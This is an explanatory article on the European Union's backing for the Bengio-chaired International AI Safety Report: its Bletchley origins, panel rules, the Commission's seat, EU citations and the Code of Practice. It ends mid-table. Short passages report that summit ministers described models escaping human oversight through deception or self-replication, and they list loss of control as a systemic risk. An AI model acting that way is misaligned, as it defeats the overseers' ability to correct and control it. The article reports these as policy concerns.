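# The European Union's support for the International AI Safety Report chaired by Yoshua Bengio

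## What the EU agreed to at Bletchley Park and how the report is made

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, chairs the series. It originated at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where the European Union and 29 countries agreed to support it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report was first called the "State of the Science" report and then, for a while, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

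Ursula von der Leyen attended the Bletchley summit as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Council of the EU brings together the governments of the 27 member states. The European AI Office, which did not yet exist at the time of the summit, is the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI and works with AI safety bodies abroad. Those rules are a chapter of the EU's AI Act, which was in the last stage of negotiation in November 2023 and became law in 2024. General-purpose AI is also the subject of the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, such as generating text, images or audio.

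### The Chair's statement of 2 November 2023

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). On the first day, the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a general political text on AI risk. The International AI Safety Report comes from a shorter text that Britain issued as chair on the second day, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023). It records that the countries represented "have agreed to support the development of" an international, independent and inclusive report on frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day,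 plus some narrow systems with harmful capabilities.

The rest of the statement describes the report. Britain had commissioned Bengio to chair it. A group of academics would help him, and an Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives from the attending countries and "other partner countries", would advise. The report would cover only the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models. It would summarise the best existing research, without producing any of its own, and point out where more work was needed, in time for the next summit.

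The report would also make no policy or regulatory recommendations, though the British government wanted it to inform policy at home and internationally. This restriction probably suited the EU better than most, because the EU was weeks away from a deal on a law covering the same models. A report with recommendations, produced through a process run by another government, could easily have become a commentary on that law.

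The statement made Britain responsible for running the report's secretariat. In a 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee chair, DSIT, the British department for science and technology, said the secretariat was in the UK's AI Safety Institute. By 2026 the institute had become the AI Security Institute, and the secretariat had staff both there and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works. The British Crown owns the report's copyright.

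"Support" is a vague word, and the parallel wording in the Chair's summary is not much clearer. There, all the countries "welcomed the UK's initiative", and digital ministers were "pleased to commit to working together" on the report. Neither text requires the governments to do anything specific, such as contribute money, accept the findings, or cite or consult them when making law. Nor did the governments reserve any right to approve the finished report.

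The closest thing to an obligation falls on the panel's members, not the governments that nominated them. The UK government's notice listing the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, states that members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". It does not specify how this applies to the nominee of the EU, which has 27 member countries. An EU institution that cites the report therefore does so by choice and would break no promise by ignoring it.

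### How the EU could join a text about "countries"

The Chair's statement is about what countries agreed, and the EU has its own entry in the list of countries represented. Because the EU is not a country, the British drafters included an editor's note at the end that extends "countries" to international organisations acting within their "legislative or executive competences". The EU's competences are the powers its member states have given it by treaty. The Bletchley Declaration has the same note.

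The EU therefore took part in its own right, within the limits of its powers, and member states could take part separately. Six of them have their own entries on the list: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 21 do not.

Within the EU, the Commission needs the member states' agreement before it endorses even a non-binding text with foreign governments. The Court of Justice confirmed the Council's say over such texts in 2016, and the Council of the EU's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) passed on the working arrangements that followed. For Bletchley the procedure took less than a week:

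- On 25 October 2023 the final version of the summit communiqué went to the member states, under the title *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023).
- On 27 October their ambassadors decided on a vote in writing. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023) called for a yes or no by five o'clock on 30 October.
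- All delegations voted in favour, as the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) records.

They voted on the communiqué, meaning the Declaration. Neither voting notice names the report. It would have been hard for the communiqué to name it, because the final text reached Brussels a day before Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, first announced his plans for the report in public. On 26 October he said he would propose an expert panel and a "State of AI Science" report the following week (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

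The gap in the EU's mandate is smaller than it looks, because the Chair's statement needed no signature and Britain used it to present the report as part of a commitment in the Declaration, which the member states had approved, to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks. Still, the EU's backing for this particular report rests on a general vote and an entry in a list. The procedure for the Seoul summit in May 2024 was more thorough. The Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) describes how the Commission showed drafts of three named texts to a working party of national officials and later submitted versions that reflected their comments.

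### Who writes, who comments and who decides

The British government published the working rules on 1 February 2024, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). It set them alone, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, point out. For a member of the panel the process runs like this:

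1. A government or organisation nominates the member. The secretariat assembles the panel, but the nominations determine who sits on it. (The Chair picks the writers and the senior advisers.)
2. The panel meets at least twice during the making of each report, with the Chair presiding, and comments on drafts.
3. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits.
4. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. Where they fail, the Chair decides.
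5. The panel receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The Chair also has the final say on the report's scope, its writers, and its content, down to the wording. Nominees, including the Commission official who holds the EU's seat, can therefore argue and dissent on the record but cannot block a sentence. Pouget and colleagues report that Ireland's representative dissented in the interim report, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative".

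British ministers liked to compare the project with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate science. *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government press release that announced the panel, credits the IPCC as an inspiration for the rules. But the two differ sharply in the role governments play. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and a full cycle typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. Bengio's team delivered an interim report about six months after the summit, and no government approved any of it.

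The faster process also commits governments to less. A government that has approved an IPCC summary will find it awkward to disown the science later, whereas the EU has approved nothing in Bengio's report. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The EU's seat on the panel gave it the chance to comment, but doesn't show that it agrees with the report.

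The 2024 rules covered only the interim and first full reports, and included a plan to review the rules themselves before any later report. In July 2025 their landing page, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still showed only one update, to the list of members. The process that Bengio and colleagues describe in the 2026 edition looks somewhat looser for panel members. Outside experts read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society, and the writers take up comments "where appropriate". The panel "provided technical feedback only". That account includes no equivalent of the right to record a differing view.

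The report's scope has also changed, first widening and then narrowing. The 2023 statement called for a narrow report on frontier AI. The interim report, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was broader, and its subjects included bias, disinformation, environmental harm, privacy and copyright. For 2026, the team limited the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability and dropped bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. This second full report is closer in scope to what the EU agreed to support than the first was.

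### The count of members

Accounts of who backed the report give different numbers, mostly because their authors are counting different lists.

| List | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 | EU | 29 |
| Chair's statement, 2 November 2023 | 29 (Mexico added) | EU | 30 |
| First advisory panel, February 2024 | 30 (New Zealand added) | EU, UN | 32 |
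| Advisory panel, July 2025 | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |
| Advisory panel in the 2026 report | 29 (no United States) | EU, UN, OECD | 32 |

Pouget and colleagues, who write of 28 countries and the EU, are using the Declaration's list. DSIT arrived at "30 nations present" by counting the EU as a nation. The rules of February 2024 provide for 31 representatives from the nations present at Bletchley, plus one from the UN, but the Chair's statement has only 30 entries. The extra seat belongs to New Zealand, which is on neither Bletchley list and joined the Declaration only in October 2024. The British press release and the panel notice both refer to nations *invited* to the summit, which is consistent with New Zealand having a seat without being listed as present.

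The July 2025 figure includes seats for Australia and the Philippines, which had not yet nominated anyone. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had joined by then. The United States had a nominee on the July 2025 list but is not among the countries named in the 2026 report, so the total falls back to 32.

### What von der Leyen had asked for

Von der Leyen called for a global scientific body on AI more than six weeks before Sunak did. On 10 September 2023, in *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she told leaders in New Delhi that AI needed "a similar body to the IPCC" and that the effort should eventually reach the wider United Nations. Three days later, in her annual address to the European Parliament, von der Leyen (2023) said the body would cover both the risks of AI and "its benefits for humanity", with scientists, technology companies and independent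 experts "all around the table". The aim was a fast, globally coordinated response.

The Bletchley Declaration contains one phrase from that address almost word for word. She had called for "a global approach to understanding the impact of AI in our societies"; the Declaration places the shared scientific work in the context of "a wider global approach" and otherwise uses the same words. The Commission's negotiators may have put the phrase there, but the similarity is only suggestive, and the phrase is bland enough that someone else could have borrowed it.

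By the time she spoke at Bletchley, von der Leyen's emphasis had shifted. In her prepared text, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she referred to the IPCC idea in the past tense ("At that time, I thought about something like the IPCC for climate") and then described a framework with four parts: independent scientists with the means to evaluate AI systems, international testing standards, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and a system of alerts. She did not mention the report, although Britain issued the statement on it that same day. The UK government's note on her meeting with Sunak that morning, *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023), does not mention it either. According to the note, the two discussed "a better global understanding" of frontier AI, and Sunak welcomed the EU's support for the Declaration.

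The report meets her September proposal fairly well on speed and on independent experts from many countries. It does badly on benefits, which it mentions but does not set out to assess. It also only partly involves companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition, but they neither wrote it nor had their own seats on the panel. She had wanted a body, whereas the report began as a one-year project with a single UN seat. The UN's own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 with 40 experts, is closer to what she wanted. Bengio is a co-chair, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its first report covers opportunities as well as risks, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on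 AI governance* (2026).

The report fits von der Leyen's November framework much less closely. Only the first of the framework's four parts concerns science, and in it she called for publicly funded researchers with supercomputers who could evaluate AI systems themselves. Bengio's writers summarise published work, and Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the writers had no mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data. The other three parts cover testing standards, incident reports and alerts, which are work for a regulator. Von der Leyen already had the European AI Office in mind for this, and told the summit that it could oversee the most advanced models along the lines of her four parts.

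## The Commission's seat on the panel and its input to the reports

Juha Heikkilä, who holds the EU's seat on the advisory panel, came to work in the European AI Office. Bengio's interim report of May 2024 lists him under DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy. The first full report, which the UK government published in January 2025, lists him under the AI Office, and the UK government's July 2025 list of panel members adds his job title, Adviser for Artificial Intelligence. The AI Office is part of DG Connect and was still taking shape in early 2024, so his listed affiliation may have changed more than his job did.

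Juha Heikkilä develops the international side of the EU's AI strategy and represents the Commission in talks with other governments and international bodies, according to an undated OECD profile. Before that, he led a Commission unit that was instrumental in the EU's first AI strategy, in 2018, and oversaw a large research funding programme that included a €700 million partnership with the robotics industry. He has a doctorate in linguistics from Cambridge. He is a policy official, but he knows European AI research well from having funded it. He does not seem to have commented publicly on the report, so there is no first-hand account of how he has used the seat.

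Heikkilä almost certainly held the seat for the 2026 edition as well, and so for all three editions. The 2026 report lists the countries and organisations with seats but leaves the members' names to a linked web page. However, its suggested citation lists the contributors group by group, and one alphabetical block of 32 names matches the number of seats. Heikkilä is in that block, and nobody else in it is known to work for the Commission.

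### Officials and academics

Governments could nominate whomever they liked, and the EU's own members made quite different choices. The posts below are from the July 2025 list.

| Seat | Nominee in July 2025 | Post | In the 2026 author list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Juha Heikkilä | Adviser for Artificial Intelligence, European AI Office | Yes |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | National coordinator for AI, General Directorate of Enterprises | No |
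| Germany | Antonio Krüger | Chief executive, German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | Yes |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Deputy head, Research Ireland (a public research funder) | No |
| Italy | Andrea Monti | Legal expert for the government's undersecretary for digital transformation | Yes |
| Netherlands | Haroon Sheikh | Senior research fellow, Scientific Council for Government Policy | Yes |
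| Spain | Nuria Oliver | Director, ELLIS Alicante (a research institute) | Yes |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists four panel members who were not on the July list. Two represent Australia and the Philippines, which had nobody on the panel in July. The other two represent France and Ireland, where Jonathan Collas presumably replaced Avrin and Aoife McLysaght replaced Seoighe.

The EU and France clearly sent officials, while Germany and Spain sent people who run research institutes. Job titles are only a rough guide to what kind of person a government sent, since Monti was listed at the University of Chieti-Pescara in the interim report and at the Italian prime minister's office in the next one. By a rough count, a little over half of the 31 people on the panel's July 2025 list worked for a ministry, a public agency or an international organisation. China's nominee came from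 its Academy of Sciences, Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony, and the American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department.

The difference probably affects how freely a member can speak. If the head of a Spanish research institute calls a draft chapter weak, that is a scientist's opinion, but the same remark from a Commission official can sound like the Commission's position. Heikkilä also works for the body that enforces the EU's rules on the models under discussion, so he had more reason than most to be discreet. His job also made him well placed to notice where a draft misdescribed those rules and to take findings back to the Commission.

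The other 21 member states had no seat of their own, so only the EU's seat could represent them, though perhaps only loosely. Heikkilä answers to the Commission, and the member lists do not show whether he shared drafts with national governments, as the Commission did with the texts for the Seoul summit. People from those countries could still contribute in other ways. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden, for example, was a senior adviser to the first full report, a role that does not involve speaking for a government.

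Seoighe told Silicon Republic (*'The stakes are high'*, 2025) that as a panel member he acted as a conduit between the report and Ireland's AI researchers, and he named three of them. One, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, became a senior adviser. There is no comparable account from the Commission, which has a much larger pool of experts to draw on.

### What the panel contributed, and what anyone can trace to the EU

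In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanks the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for its later comments on the full draft. Influence over scope matters because a topic missing from the outline is hard to add later. But Bengio thanks all 32 members together and does not say which member asked for what.

The interim report covered "general-purpose AI" rather than the frontier AI of the Bletchley statement. It is unclear whether the Commission influenced this change. "General-purpose AI" is the AI Act's term, but the Bletchley Declaration had used it too. Bengio says the report focused on this kind of AI because it had advanced especially fast, and he defends the decision in his closing note without crediting it to any panel member.

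It is impossible to tell from the interim report or the first full report what Heikkilä asked for, or whether he asked for anything. Neither has an annex of members' comments, and the rules did not require the secretariat to publish them. Any written comments he made should be in the files of the Commission and the British secretariat. Freedom-of-information laws cover both, with exceptions for international relations.

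What the interim report does have is a page at the back headed "Differing views". It has two entries, both from Seoighe:

- The first is the complaint about the report's negative tone. He worried that the language made the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.
- The second is a request for future editions. He wanted them to assess what generative AI does to the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulatory approaches alongside technical fixes. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments before AI systems are developed and deployed, and called their absence "a significant omission".

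One might have expected the Commission to raise the point about rights. The AI Act, which the member states finally approved that same month, requires public bodies and some companies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. But the entry is from Ireland alone, and the reason isn't clear from the page. Heikkilä may have made the same point and let it drop, thought one note was enough, or considered the subject out of place in a review of the science.

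His silence does not necessarily mean he agreed. The page covers only disagreements that remained at the end of the process. A comment on an early draft would not appear there if the writers accepted it, or if they rejected it and the member chose not to go on record. An official might well prefer not to be seen criticising a project run by another government. No other panel member added an entry either, including those from China and the United States, and it would be unreasonable to conclude from this that these two governments agreed about AI in May 2024. The experts wrote in the interim report that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

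The lack of recorded dissent from the EU does not show that it influenced the reports either. The EU may have had no need to dissent because it had already got what it wanted in the meetings, but the record would look the same if it had made no comments at all.

### What changed in the first full report

The contents list of the first full report has no "Differing views" page. Perhaps nobody took up the offer this time, or a dissent sits in a footnote instead. The full report differs from the interim one in several other ways:

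- The number of experts rose from 75 to 96.
- Companies could now comment. Bengio had kept them out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. For the full report, 14 companies served as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as did 19 civil society groups.
- The writers added a section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.
- The section on environmental risks grew from two pages at most to about eleven.
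- A separate section on technical approaches to fairness disappeared from the contents, while bias kept its place among the risks.
- The writers reorganised the text for policymakers and pointed out more clearly where evidence was missing.

Some of these changes can be traced to the Chair. In his note at the end of the interim report, Bengio promised to take evidence from companies and civil society, to cover more of the literature and to cover the environment in more depth. Panel members may have suggested some of those ideas to him beforehand, but he does not say so. The foreword to the full report credits the other changes to the contributing experts as a group.

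The only change linked to a named panel member again came from Ireland. Seoighe told Silicon Republic that Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" dealt with this in later versions. This is his own account, and he describes the addition as "a reference to the impact on the individuals", which is less than the discussion of rights assessments he had asked for in May 2024. The contents list has no heading on human rights, so the additions must be inside other sections. No one can document even this much influence for the EU. Recorded objections also don't reliably show who prevailed, since Seoighe complained more openly than any other member in 2024 but was fairly satisfied by January 2025.

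The EU may have had some influence separately from the Commission's seat, through contributors who also worked on EU rules.

### The panel in 2026

In October 2025, Bengio's team began publishing short updates between the yearly editions, and these updates described the panel differently. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), limits the panel's role to technical feedback, in the same words as the 2026 edition, and states that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. Bengio and colleagues repeated this in the second update, in November.

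This appears to be a smaller role than in 2024, when the panel helped to shape the report's scope, but the wording may only be a careful disclaimer. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio attributes the narrower focus on emerging risks to "extensive consultation" without naming those consulted, who could easily have included the panel. The wording suits the Commission either way, because it would be awkward for an AI Office official to sit on a body that seemed to endorse another regulator's approach or to judge the EU's own.

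The 2026 edition leaves the United States off the list of countries on the panel. The change probably came after November 2025, since both 2025 updates still give the number of countries as 30. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier versions and then declined to back the final one. Its reasons for declining are unclear.

The United States is known to have commented on drafts, though the published list of contributors does not reflect this, so the lack of traceable EU comments does not mean that Heikkilä made none. The American case also shows that a government could drop out. The EU stayed on the list when the country with the leading AI companies did not, which is modest evidence that the Commission still wanted its name on the project, whatever it thought of the text.

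## How EU institutions have cited the report

The Commission has kept its name on the report, but EU institutions have seldom cited it. The only clear citations are in two statements that the EU joined at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when only the interim report existed. Leaving aside the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted, no official EU text appears to cite either full edition.

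This section begins with the summit statements because a citation in a statement that the member states have approved is much stronger evidence of the EU's position than one in a study by an outside academic.

### The summit statements

The strongest citation is in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, which leaders adopted at the AI Seoul Summit and which is dated 21 May 2024. In it, the EU and ten countries named the report as an example of the scientific assessments they intended to use to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate". The EU thus endorsed the British government's aim, stated at Bletchley, that the report should inform policy.

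The commitment applies only "where appropriate", so each signatory can decide when the report is relevant. Any use must also be in line with the signatories' own "governance frameworks", which for the EU means the AI Act. The leaders didn't specify an edition. They used the name the series adopted eight months later, with the first full report, so they seem to have been backing the series rather than the contents of the interim version.

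Ministers were less enthusiastic the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative "note the publication" of the interim report and look forward to the final one. "Note" is about the most neutral verb diplomats use. The ministers also resolved to work together on "future evidence-based reports on AI risk", which would cover a successor from any organisation.

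Neither Seoul text cites the report for a finding. The ministers describe how a model might help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight through deception or by replicating itself. The interim report covers both subjects, but the ministers mention it only in their closing section, as a project they support. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the report influenced their list of severe risks.

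The final statement of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, does not mention the first full report, which had been published twelve days before the summit opened. The signatories were 58 countries, including all 27 EU member states, plus the EU itself and the African Union Commission. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and reaffirmed their commitment to start a scientific panel on AI at the UN. The ministers in Seoul had asked for the report in time for Paris, so I doubt the omission was an oversight.

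It is harder to establish who left the report out. France and India co-chaired the summit and presumably controlled the drafting, yet Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, had praised the report in a UK government press release and said the work "must be perpetuated in the long term". The version sent to national delegations in Brussels on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), doesn't mention the report either, so nobody removed it at the summit. The drafters did make other late changes, such as replacing a sentence about mapping existing areas of AI governance with a vaguer one about taking note of discussions elsewhere.

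The member states had already voted by then. According to the Council of the EU, all delegations backed the text on the evening of 6 February. Only Italy attached a statement, which concerned a separate initiative on public-interest AI and not the report's absence from the text.

Torchio (2025) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, found it telling in *The Paris Summit* that the signatories made no substantial commitments on safety despite the report's publication. Torchio also writes that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the UN. American pressure may explain why the summit declaration doesn't mention the report, but this explanation is not very satisfying, because the environment and the UN both stayed in the text and the United States refused to sign anyway. Britain, whose AI institute housed the report's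 secretariat, also refused to sign.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi a year later, also mentions neither the UN panel nor the second full report, which had come out earlier that month. This time the United States, Britain and China were all among the 87 countries that endorsed the text alongside the EU. A citation would have been odd, since the declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". National officials had received an almost identical draft on 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

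The European Commission's announcement, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), also does not mention the report. It mainly covers recruiting Indian technology workers, a competition to build large European models, and AI for cancer and heart screening. The announcement is better evidence of the Commission's priorities than the declaration, which nearly 90 parties had to accept.

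### Official texts and research for the institutions

The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (May 2026), a resolution on trade, does not cite the International AI Safety Report, although a citation would clearly have fit. Members wanted the Commission to seek a "global minimum floor of protections" against the gravest dangers of advanced AI, and they named three international initiatives that could help: the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's ethics framework. They don't seem to have objected to citing outside experts, since their background documents include Mario Draghi's and Enrico Letta's reports on the European economy. But because the resolution is about trade, the omission is weak evidence of whether Parliament cites the report elsewhere.

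The AI Office's main web page, the European Commission's *European AI Office*, describes the Office's international work only in general terms and does not mention the report. It lists an adviser for international affairs, probably Heikkilä's post. It also mentions a scientific panel of independent experts, which is separate from Bengio's advisory panel and the UN's. The AI Act provides for this panel, so the Office has its own formal source of scientific advice and needs Bengio's report less than a government without such a source.

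In July 2026 the Office also published findings from a forum of more than 100 experts on frontier AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), the experts said that models had gone in roughly three years from struggling with basic tasks to approaching the limits of current tests. The announcement credits only the forum's experts, although Bengio's report would be a natural source for this claim. However, announcements rarely include references, and the Commission adds that the findings are not its official position.

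Web searches under the report's name for Commission guidelines, AI Office news, Parliament resolutions and Parliament's research briefings found no EU text that cites it. Citations may still exist, because search engines can easily miss a footnote in a long PDF and the searches did not cover Council conclusions or the Commission's AI strategies. The guidelines on general-purpose AI that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, which run to more than 30 pages, could also contain a citation.

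Research for the institutions is more likely to cite the report, because researchers have to give their sources. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, released six outside studies on general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) describes them as groundwork for applying the AI Act, and the JRC worked closely with the AI Office on them.

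One of the six covers many of the same topics as Bengio's report. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) asks how regulators should decide which models pose a systemic risk under the AI Act. He proposes combining tests of general capability with tests for specific harms: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. His 23 references do not include Bengio's report.

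The sources Vanschoren does cite suggest a reason. For example, he cites the original measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, for the trend in how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Writers who need a particular number usually cite the study that produced it, and may leave out the review that led them to it. Citation counts therefore probably understate how many people in and around the Commission have read the report.

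A citation in this study would not have shown much about the EU's position, because the study carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's opinion. The JRC editors add that the views are the authors' own.

On 3 September 2025, Bengio presented the report in person at the annual conference of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors financial stability. His slides, *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), devote one of their 17 pages to the report and link to it at the end. They cover several of the risks it discusses, including job losses, concentrated power, cyberattacks and loss of control. Bengio also went beyond the report, which makes no policy recommendations, by calling for international treaties on AI safety and promoting his own research organisation, LawZero.

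Here the author was citing his own work. The invitation shows that the Board wanted to hear from him, but not that it accepted the report's findings. It is unclear whether the Board has used those findings in its later work.

### The UN panel as a rival

Some of the EU's silence may reflect a preference for another forum. Before the first full report came out, there was already debate about whether the British-led project should continue in that form. In August 2024 Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, praised the interim report but listed several limits. It left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect societies on a large scale. It focused on risks, although many governments care at least as much about benefits. Most of the countries involved were rich, and the public had no way to submit views.

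They did not think that a better-designed report could fix all of this, because the remedies conflict. Bringing in more countries and topics wins political support, but it slows the work and gives governments more to fight over. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous, but much of the newest evidence is in the hands of AI companies. Their answer was to have two reports:

- The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks. Governments would take part in writing it, as they do at the IPCC.
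- Independent scientists would produce a narrow one every year on the risks of advanced AI. This would be much like Bengio's report, but with more countries, a wider range of data and a permanent home.

Government officials who help write a report are more likely to accept it, but the main argument for keeping the second report independent is that they may also water it down, especially where the science is uncertain and the writers have to judge how likely a future scenario is. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues feared that if the UN ran both reports, the yearly one could lose its speed, focus and independence.

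Three possible hosts for the report were considered. The international network of AI safety institutes was the logical successor, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had a good record with similar work but a rather exclusive membership. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was less tied to geopolitical disputes but had weaker funding. The network would probably have suited the EU best, because the AI Office acts as the EU's safety institute. None of the three took over.

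The UN did not follow the Carnegie advice either. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because it might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The UN's panel consists of experts who serve in a personal capacity, review existing research, report every year and prescribe no policy, a mandate close to Bengio's.

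The EU has nevertheless backed the panel. Signatories to the Paris statement had already committed to it in February 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) is much warmer than anything the EU has said about Bengio's report. Daphné Barbotte, an EU diplomat, delivered the statement to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 on behalf of the EU and its member states. She called the panel's forthcoming report "essential" for the UN's talks on AI governance and told the co-chairs they had the EU's support. She did not mention Bengio's report, even though Bengio was one of the co-chairs she was addressing.

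Barbotte may have been criticizing Bengio's report when she said, "Many reports on AI risks and opportunities focus exclusively on LLMs and AGI" (large language models and artificial general intelligence), and asked whether the panel would give equal attention to robots and industrial AI. Bengio's report is an obvious candidate because it covers only general-purpose AI. But that category is wider than language models, and she could have meant other reports.

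The EU seems to want the UN panel to cover much of what Bengio's report leaves out. It suggested nine subjects for short briefs between the panel's annual reports. These include the environment, which Bengio's team dropped from the 2026 edition, and education and human rights checks, both of which Seoighe requested in his 2024 dissent. Another is AI's contribution to development and well-being, which is close to the "benefits for humanity" in von der Leyen's original proposal.

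The preference also has institutional reasons. Every EU member state belongs to the UN, but only six had their own seats on Bengio's advisory panel, and the UN panel works under a mandate from the General Assembly rather than rules that the British government wrote. The EU need not abandon the older report. Barbotte asked the UN panel to maintain "synergies with other relevant AI initiatives", which could include the report, but she did not say how the two should divide the work.

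Bengio may settle that himself, as he has a leading role in both reports. Pouget and colleagues recommended some coordination between the two, such as joint events and shared advisers, but cautioned that too much entanglement could slow or compromise the independent one. A shared chair links the reports more closely than joint events or shared advisers would.

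## The report and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Code of Practice is the EU text that drew most openly on the report, although its final version doesn't mention the report. The AI Act sets out, in broad terms, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and extra duties for providers of the most capable ones. The Code is a voluntary document that details one way to meet them. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Three drafts came out between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

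Because the experts were independent, a citation in one of their drafts shows what they relied on. It doesn't commit the Commission.

### The people

All 13 signed the opening statement of the first draft, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Five of them also contributed to the report:

- Bengio chaired the Code's group on technical risk mitigation.
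- Daniel Privitera, the report's lead writer, was one of Bengio's vice-chairs.
- Rishi Bommasani, a writer of the report, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.
- Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, chaired the group on governance.
- Nuria Oliver, Spain's member of the report's advisory panel, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright.

The first full report also thanks a sixth, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Bengio's other vice-chair, so everyone who led the technical mitigation group had some connection to the report. In the autumn of 2024, Bengio and Privitera were finishing the first full report while drafting a code for the AI Office, Heikkilä's employer.

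The overlap is smaller for the list of risks. Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl led the group on identifying and assessing risks, which presumably did most of the work on that list, and none of them is among the six. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the final chapter about the most capable models, names nine people, including Privitera, Schaake and Rajkumar but not Oliver or Bommasani.

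More contributors to the report have since taken up EU roles. In June 2026 several joined the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which can alert the AI Office to dangerous models. One was Mantas Mazeika, who helped write the interim report. These appointments came too late to affect the Code, but they suggest that the EU and Bengio recruit from the same fairly small pool of people.

### Two lists and two meanings of "systemic risk"

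The first draft lists six risks that companies would have to treat as systemic, while the final chapter lists four "specified" ones. The table compares both lists with the interim report, the only edition published when drafting began.

| Risk | Interim report, May 2024 | First draft, November 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Listed | Specified |
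| Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Malicious use | Listed | Specified |
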